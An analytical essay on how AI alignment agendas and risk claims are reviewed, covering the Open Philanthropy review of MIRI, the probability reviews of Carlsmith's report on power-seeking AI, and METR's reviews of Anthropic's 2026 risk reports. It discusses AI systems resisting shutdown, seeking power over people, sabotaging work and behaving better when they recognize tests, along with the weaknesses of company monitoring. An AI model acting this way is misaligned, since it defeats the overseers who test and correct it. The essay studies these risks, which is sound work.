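Yudkowsky's example was an off switch. People joke that it might be dangerous to hold the switch for a powerful AI. It takes some thought to turn that joke into the research problem of how to make a system indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution that failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who had read it would know that the problem was open. He compared the simple idea of causal models with the many difficult theorems Judea Pearl later proved about them.

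This is a good objection to Open Philanthropy's question about how long a graduate student would need to derive a result. The answer measures how hard the result is to prove after someone has posed the problem. It largely misses the work of finding the right problem, which is often harder and always less visible afterwards.

But the reviewers didn't just say that they could have thought of MIRI's simple ideas. They also questioned the ideas themselves, asking why these properties were the right ones and what a guarantee about the distant future had to do with a system acting now. Nor can an outsider use Yudkowsky's argument to tell an important simple idea from a trivial one. Causal models gained their reputation because other researchers found uses for them. A simple result in alignment could gain one in the same way, but only after somebody outside MIRI used it.

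If difficulty is a poor sign of usefulness, praise for the difficulty of the theorem-prover paper also shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of MIRI's agenda much.

### The 2016 grant

Because of its doubts about MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

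Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others did, and the advisers and staff broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. Its unusual pessimism added variety to a small field. Its senior staff had also spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so the size of the grant was very weak evidence of its technical verdict.

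The funder also acknowledged that it might be wrong. It noted that Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have seen something the others missed, or people who already like a subject may spend longer on it. De Grey and Estep's team had disagreed about much the same thing in the SENS Challenge, where each side thought further study would prove it right.

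MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and said most of the criticisms were reasonable. It said it was more confident than the reviewers that the two April papers were steps in the right direction, because they had led directly to logical induction.

### Conflicts of interest

The reviewers' interests probably inclined them both for and against MIRI's agenda. All four technical advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a different set of research problems closer to mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding such work. One adviser's list of better approaches than MIRI's included work by Christiano and Steinhardt, though the list was labeled "very biased". The advisers judged the relevance of MIRI's research by comparing it with other research the funder might support.

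Personal relationships would more likely have helped MIRI than hurt it. Dewey had worked with the institute before. The grant announcement originally included a section on relationships between the people involved. One donor found it painful to read and complained that analysts and the people they assess shouldn't share a house or date one another's coworkers. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* states that it removed most of its published disclosures from August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It still required investigators to disclose relationships internally, but readers now have less information for judging how much to trust the review.

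Friends of MIRI had some reason to go easy on it, so their negative technical findings are more believable. The same ties make the decision to give $500,000 despite those findings somewhat less convincing. MIRI's staff also read the announcement before publication, which helps catch mistakes but may have softened some of the language.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published an essay about the central part of the agenda, including logical uncertainty. Despite his 100 hours, he couldn't write a detailed argument for the research that satisfied both him and MIRI. He instead argued more simply that if nobody has a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

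He gave about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the other research that would take place. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, because this would fit the machine learning methods of the time.

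Dewey gave two main reasons for doubting that MIRI's theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no one who had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a problem in a working AI system. He also thought good basic research would have attracted more strong supporters among AI researchers by then. He didn't think MIRI's unusual style could explain the lack of support, because most of the reviewers had described the papers accurately and some had praised the theorem-prover work.

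Dewey gave a counterexample to his own second reason. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, but few professional philosophers had adopted it. He attributed this to social factors and poor communication. He thought the AI research was different because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely were impressed, and he knew of nothing similar for the AI research.

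Soares replied that people often learn from basic theory which tools to use and whether they are making progress, and gave Bayesian probability and Claude Shannon's work as examples. He also corrected Dewey's account of MIRI's argument, saying that a serious flaw would most likely stop an AI system from working at all, or make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would use it. He was more worried about early design choices that seem minor but prove very hard to undo, such as a 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security problems decades later.

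Dewey had asked for a specific failure that the research would prevent. MIRI answered that it expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many kinds of failure. Basic science may usually work this way, but the answer leaves a funder with nothing specific to check.

A 10% estimate is more useful than "limited potential" because it lets readers see why Dewey wanted to fund some of this research while preferring other work. A 10% chance of significantly helping with a very large problem can be worth funding if few others will fund it. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose.

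### One very positive review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the figure it had rejected the year before. It hoped the grant would cover about half of MIRI's budget. It changed its position partly because it had since made other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. But the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a single machine learning researcher.

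Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher, but described them as interested in AI safety and said that at least one of its close advisers, as well as the wider field, considered them outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' views still left it skeptical of the research, and it concluded only that there was now a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

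One enthusiast can support a claim that modest, but the support is weaker if the funder consulted many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten excellent researchers has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about an agenda that will come to nothing. The chance that at least one of them is enthusiastic is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the funder had consulted only this researcher, the chance would be 10%, and the enthusiasm would be much stronger evidence. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had approached, and its announcement doesn't explain what the reviewer admired.

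The review supports Soares on one point. He had said beforehand that the two April papers were interesting mainly in combination, and the result of combining them impressed someone whose judgment the funder trusted. That makes the 2016 finding of limited progress look somewhat harsh, at least for this problem. The favorable judgment is much weaker evidence that the work is relevant, because even an excellent theory of mathematical uncertainty could be of no use to people training neural networks.

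One skeptic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favorable, and conceded after the new grant. The bet's terms and result were clear, but it tested what a funder would say next, and largely the same people made both evaluations.

### What became of the agenda

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, it gave MIRI about another $2.65 million in 2019, an amount set by combining the judgments of a committee, and about $7.7 million in 2020. Its general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 came to about $14.6 million. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI's main focus was a separate set of projects that involved more engineering than Agent Foundations, so the growing sums weren't increasingly favorable verdicts on that agenda.

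They do matter for judging the original review. Unlike American machine translation research after the ALPAC report, MIRI didn't lose its funding after a bad verdict, and its Agent Foundations team kept working for years.

MIRI then changed direction again. Its new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Later that year it closed the Agent Foundations team, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) by Abram Demski, a co-author of "Inductive Coherence".

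MIRI's stated reason for this was lack of time, which applied to the whole field, including the approaches that Open Philanthropy's advisers had preferred, so it doesn't show that MIRI thought the reviewers had been right. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI was pessimistic about solving alignment in time but somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments. One employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is a colleague's opinion, but an outsider could look for that kind of influence.

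MIRI's recent income isn't evidence either way. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI 2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funded Open Philanthropy's grants. By then, according to its plans (MIRI 2025), MIRI was working on how to halt the development of superintelligence and on getting others to warn of the danger.

In 2016, Soares thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrived first, in favor of systems whose reasoning people understood in a principled way. So far it hasn't, since the most capable systems of 2026 are products of deep learning. The advisers had said that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if advanced AI came from deep learning. They may well have been right, but MIRI could also be right in its deeper worry that systems built without a principled understanding of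 their reasoning would be extremely hard to align.

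## Asking for a probability on each premise: the reviews of Carlsmith's report on AI risk

Dewey's 10% for MIRI's research was a single number for a long chain of reasoning, so a reader who disagreed couldn't easily tell which step to dispute. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for a probability on each premise. The report assesses how dangerous AI is, not a research agenda, but few arguments about alignment have been scored in this much detail by so many people.

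### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so Carlsmith worried that a system with the wrong goal would try to gain power and resist being stopped.

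He gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming that all the earlier ones are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
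5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65\times 0.80\times 0.40\times 0.65\times 0.40\times 0.95\approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He also warned that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that plausible low and high inputs gave anything from 1% to 40%.

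In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall probability estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gave no new figures for the premises, so readers couldn't tell from it what had changed his mind.

### The invited reviewers

In its written charge, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for probabilities because even rough ones are clearer than words like "plausible". It also asked them to summarize the argument, which is an easy way to catch misreadings. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith, who worked there, but reviewers could send private comments separately.

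Carlsmith collected the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Ten reviewers let him publish their answers that year, an economist declined, and he added two more reviews later. Of the twelve published overall probabilities, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, about one in five million, and Nate Soares of MIRI gave the highest, more than 77%. The median of about 3% doesn't mean much, because a different set of reviewers would have produced a different median.

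Thorstad's total comes almost entirely from two answers, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5, though it looks like a rejection of the whole argument. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%, some 30,000 times higher. Someone hoping to change his mind would therefore do best to concentrate on whether power-seeking is hard to avoid and whether people could recover from it.

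Most of the other reviewers roughly agreed that there would be strong incentives to build these systems. They disagreed much more about when the systems would be possible, how hard alignment would be, and whether people would stop the failures in time.

Some of the disagreement was about what the premises meant. Ben Garfinkel, whose overall estimate was 0.4%, found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he was unsure which outcomes would count as permanent disempowerment. He asked about a world run by computer emulations of human minds, and Carlsmith agreed that some versions of it would be an edge case. Reviewers who count different outcomes as disempowerment can give different probabilities even if they expect the same future.

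### Two reviewers with the same total

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both gave totals of about 2%. A panel that had asked only for the total would have recorded them as agreeing.

| Premise | Wallace | Anonymous engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 30% | 80% |
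| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 95% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 75% | 90% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | No number | 70% |

Wallace doubted that anyone would build these systems by 2070. He also suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's goals fairly well before they could build it, which would make alignment easier. The engineer expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but thought people would learn from smaller failures and prevent the enormous ones.

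New evidence should therefore affect them very differently. If somebody built such a system tomorrow and neither reviewer changed any other answer, Wallace's total would rise from 2% to 17% (treating his missing answer as 100%), while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. But if a power-seeking AI then caused a trillion dollars of damage, both would put the chance of catastrophe above 60%, which readers couldn't have inferred from the 2% totals alone.

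### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. At least 18 took part, including at least ten whom the company classed as AI experts. They answered separately at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgments. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers in May 2023.

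The table gives these medians beside Carlsmith's original numbers. The last two columns multiply each premise by all the earlier ones.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all so far | Superforecasters, all so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
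| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and they nearly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure. But Carlsmith gave such a failure a 38% chance of leading to existential catastrophe, while their medians imply 2%. The superforecasters apparently expected people to recover, and many doubted that losing power would necessarily ruin humanity's future. Carlsmith considered that last question largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant.

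The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some idea of what might change such forecasters' minds. During part of 2023, 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, discussed AI risk with 11 people who were more concerned. The skeptics' most important open questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment research. Evidence that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other. The groups also disagreed less about the risk over longer periods, so part of the dispute was about timing.

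It is hard to know how much weight the superforecasters' numbers deserve. They earned their reputations on questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody can pay a bonus for accuracy about 2070 until decades from now. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. The same group gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's powerful planning systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

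Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he recognized that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. By that reasoning, a reader should decide before a review how each possible verdict would change their opinion.

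### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Soares thought much of Carlsmith's 5% came from his method of multiplying the probabilities of separate premises. Yudkowsky had raised the same objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

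Nobody disputes the rule for multiplying probabilities:

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ and }C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A\text{ and }B)$$

Yudkowsky argued that people misuse the method of assigning a probability to each premise and multiplying the results. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early premises had come true, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, which become tiny when multiplied.

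An example with invented numbers shows how large the first error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI badly. If it does, each of four bad events has an independent 90% chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each event considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives about 6%, but the correct answer is about 33%. The first event is strong evidence that the world is handling AI badly, so the chances of the second, third and fourth, given that the earlier ones happened, rise to 82%, 89% and 90%. A reviewer who gives the reasonable-sounding answer of 50% each time underestimates the risk by a factor of five.

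Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, pointed out that giving even odds to each of six premises produces 1 in 64 (1.6%), while doing the same with three produces 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's 5% lay between them. Soares's own estimates were 77% using three premises and 69% using six, though he thought both were too low.

Soares also showed that the same method could favor pessimists. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but they show that the answer can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to hold. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive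 risk models* summarizes his later description of the danger as several conditions, any of which could cause catastrophe.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability, and merging the steps would hide this. He thought nearly every story of AI catastrophe involved most of his premises, so the routes he had left out probably accounted for no more than half of the risk. He also objected that Soares's three conditions for survival weren't strictly necessary, since if the problem was easy, people might solve it in less than 20 years.

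Forecasting experience offers some support for estimating in stages. In the discussion of a Facebook post by Jeff Kaufman, a forecasting tournament participant said the top forecasters used this method all the time. Yudkowsky had ridiculed Kaufman's estimate for cryonics. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepted that people could misuse the method but defended it.

The reviews contain a partial test, because some people gave a total they hadn't calculated from the premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. Both stated totals are higher than the products, as Soares would expect. The second gap may be partly due to arithmetic, since the median of several people's products needn't equal the product of their medians. Still, organizers should ask for the total separately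 and have reviewers explain any large difference. Good Judgment's survey included a question much like this.

The bias also can't explain most of the spread between reviewers. Soares and Thorstad assessed the same argument, yet their overall probabilities differed by a factor of more than a million.

### More recent attempts

People were still arguing about Carlsmith's numbers in 2025. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked him for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the premise concerned strong incentives to build systems with all three properties, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Two people then discussed betting on the premise, but Carlsmith had set no dollar threshold for incentives, as he had for damage, and they disagreed about what counted as "strong". One would have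 accepted $1 billion of annual spending, while the other had much more in mind.

In his review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a probability for each of five stages. He estimated a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, then a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the systems can defeat humanity. The product of these estimates is 2.6%.

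Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied stage by stage. Harms thought the list left out gradual loss of control and the possibility that one rogue system could do enough damage even if most were aligned. Bentham's Bulldog had said he was allowing for what each stage implied about the next, but Harms didn't think saying so was enough. Harms had first checked a paraphrase of the stages with him, but this didn't prevent every misunderstanding. A reader later suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name of one training method to mean current alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded that, if so, much of that part of the rebuttal might fail.

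Unstated assumptions cause similar trouble. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke down speakers' arguments about AI risk and found that 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. A reviewer can accept every written premise and still reject the conclusion because it also depends on an unstated one.

Researchers have also begun to use more formal procedures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a best guess and a range for each part of a risk model. It ties these estimates to particular levels of AI capability, which makes them easier to revise when a more capable AI model comes out. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) had participants rank five scenarios and estimate the variables behind the risk.

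*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the evidence for each property an AI system would need to escape human control, but deliberately doesn't combine the grades into a probability. The properties may all be necessary but still not be sufficient together, and nobody has a validated model of how they combine. Keeping the grades separate avoids false precision, but someone deciding what to fund still has to combine them.

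### From a risk to an agenda

How much an agenda would reduce risk is the difference between the total probability without its results and the total with them. Suppose an agenda would lower the probability of premise 3 by ten percentage points. With Carlsmith's numbers, the total falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. With Kokotajlo's, it falls from 44% to 38%, a reduction more than four times as large. Two reviewers who agree about what the research would achieve can therefore disagree about how much it is worth.

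These reductions also assume that the research succeeds and that AI companies use it. If there is a 10% chance of both, Carlsmith's expected reduction falls from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.13. The probabilities of the other premises might change as well, because companies that trust their systems more may give them more power.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking the individual probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers this problem for arguments that an AI system is safe, and proposes using language models as the experts in a Delphi process. In this process, experts give separate estimates and revise them after seeing the others'. Other people could rerun the process with the models, but they might get the same mistake again. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that AI should replace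 human experts, but there was strong interest in testing the idea because suitable people are scarce and expensive.

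## Who reviews alignment work from outside today, and what they are allowed to see

Experts who could review a whole alignment agenda are scarce, and funders and companies mostly ask them narrower questions. Grant panels judge proposals for single projects, and conference reviewers judge finished papers. A few outside evaluators judge AI companies' claims about the safety of their own systems. These evaluators see far more than the other reviewers, but the companies can limit what the evaluators publish.

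### Grant panels and conferences

The UK AI Security Institute, whose debate sketch was an earlier example of an agenda, also funds other people's research through the Alignment Project. In 2025 the institute awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with its staff on their budgets, plans and theory of change (the steps by which a project is supposed to lead to safer AI). Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

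About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those won. Most rejections therefore came at the early stage, which is probably easier because reviewers tend to agree more about weak proposals than about good ones. It is good that the reviewers saw a theory of change, since that is an applicant's answer to the relevance question. But the institute's staff had helped improve it, so it is weaker evidence of how well the applicants themselves understood the problem.

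The UK government names Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln as members of the project's advisory board. Bengio leads a competing agenda at LawZero, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services help fund the project. These ties may matter less for individual grants, because the advisory board guides the project as a whole while other people assess the proposals. Readers of the grant announcements learn which 60 proposals won, but not whether the reviewers expected them to work or just thought they were better than the other 740.

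Open Philanthropy, the funder that reviewed MIRI in 2016, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Earlier that year it invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas, with about $40 million to spend, and asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest. By choosing the areas, the funder had largely decided which research was relevant before anyone applied. It published the list with its reasons, so outsiders could dispute the choice. Its published grant descriptions are usually short and much less informative than the nine reviews of MIRI's papers.

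Researchers who want a finished alignment paper reviewed mostly send it to a large machine learning conference, where reviewers judge it by the same criteria as any other paper. These reviews are unusually open. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers, and ICLR, another large conference, publishes them for rejected papers too. But reviewers mainly check whether a paper's claims are well supported, so an agenda could produce ten accepted papers without anyone having assessed whether they together form a plan.

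### Evaluators of company claims

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models, does the most detailed outside reviews. For about a year it has reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic supplies the argument and evidence, and METR critiques them without having to build its own case.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, along with other material, and agreed.

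In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the AI agents they use internally. METR published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A risk report covers specific models as of a specific date, so assessing one isn't the same as assessing a research agenda. But Anthropic's argument depends partly on whether its alignment methods work, and few outsiders get to examine the evidence for that.

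### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers the models it had on July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February the rating had been "very low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. The argument for the new rating has eight main claims, which fall roughly into four groups:

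- **Capabilities:** The models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly.
- **Alignment:** Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. It also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations.
- **Safeguards:** If a model did try to do something catastrophic, Anthropic would be likely to prevent the harm. It is less confident about hidden, general misalignment, where it calls this only "somewhat likely".
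- **Other claims:** Anthropic has considered the right threats, and there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

This layout makes the argument easier to review, because a reader can accept the claim about capabilities and reject one about alignment. Anthropic also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes and therefore behaving better in them than elsewhere. The format's main weakness is that it states likelihoods in words, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers gave numbers. Two people can both call something "somewhat likely" while having quite different probabilities in mind.

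### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR published its assessment of this argument on October 20. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the work "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material missing from the public one. They therefore mostly saw evidence that one side had selected, as the cold fusion reviewers did in 2004.

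Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter METR's conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

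If METR would probably have agreed with Anthropic even if the risk had been higher, its agreement is weak evidence that the risk was low. Few of the panels described earlier were as candid as METR about what they might have missed.

METR's reason for agreeing also affects how long the agreement lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a seriously misaligned model, enough capability to do the damage, and safeguards that fail. A company puts these probabilities at 1%, 40% and 25%, each assuming the previous conditions hold. A reviewer puts them at 20%, 1% and 50%. Each set multiplies to 0.1%, so the company and the reviewer would both call the risk low. If the next model has an 80% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the company's estimate rises to 0.2% and the reviewer's to 8%.

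METR's position is closer to this reviewer's, so its agreement with Anthropic gives little support to Anthropic's alignment methods. Someone who heard only that an independent evaluator had agreed with Anthropic could easily conclude that the methods had strong support.

Some examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers that the public report made the monitoring look too good, but without the examples they can't judge by how much.

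### Agreeing with a conclusion for other reasons

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) separated the conclusion from the argument even more sharply. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

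METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if the report had been its only evidence. But METR's own tests after the model's release had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one of those fields. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

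It published two versions of this review, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one anticipating the company's corrections, and recommended the first version to readers. This was a good decision because a corrected report, though more accurate, is worse evidence of how well the company reasons without a reviewer's help.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports this year show a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) accepted the company's conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered another part of the August report. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

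| Review | What Anthropic concluded | METR on the conclusion | METR on the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Very low risk from sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment in the July models | Tentatively agreed | Limited capabilities mattered more than safeguards or alignment training |
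| November 2026 | Low risk from the July models automating research | Agreed | The models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

Counting the 2025 pilot, METR has agreed with Anthropic all five times. Anthropic may have been right each time, but a reviewer that would agree no matter what would have the same record. The column on reasons is better evidence that METR was checking, because a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had no need to write most of it.

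The two answers also inform different decisions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use this month mainly needs to know whether the risk is low. To decide whether to accept the same argument about next year's model, or whether to fund the alignment methods behind it, people need to know which parts of the argument worked. The distinction also matters for agendas. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money in 2016 largely for reasons unrelated to the research it had reviewed, so it would have been a mistake to treat the grant as approval of that research.

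### More access, but less to show for it

Five days before METR published the October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under the older terms and didn't have this access. Anthropic reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that outsiders could examine the material and report their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

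METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what evaluators with much better access can and can't tell the public. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether its models were aligned. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models between August 12 and October 29, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

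Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. Readers can't do much to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Brinsa gives an example of what the private material adds. The public version of the August risk report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

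METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than an unexplained gap, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold evidence about speeding up AI research. It is a less convincing reason to withhold evidence about monitoring failures, because other companies could use that evidence to make their own systems safer, although attackers might learn from it too.

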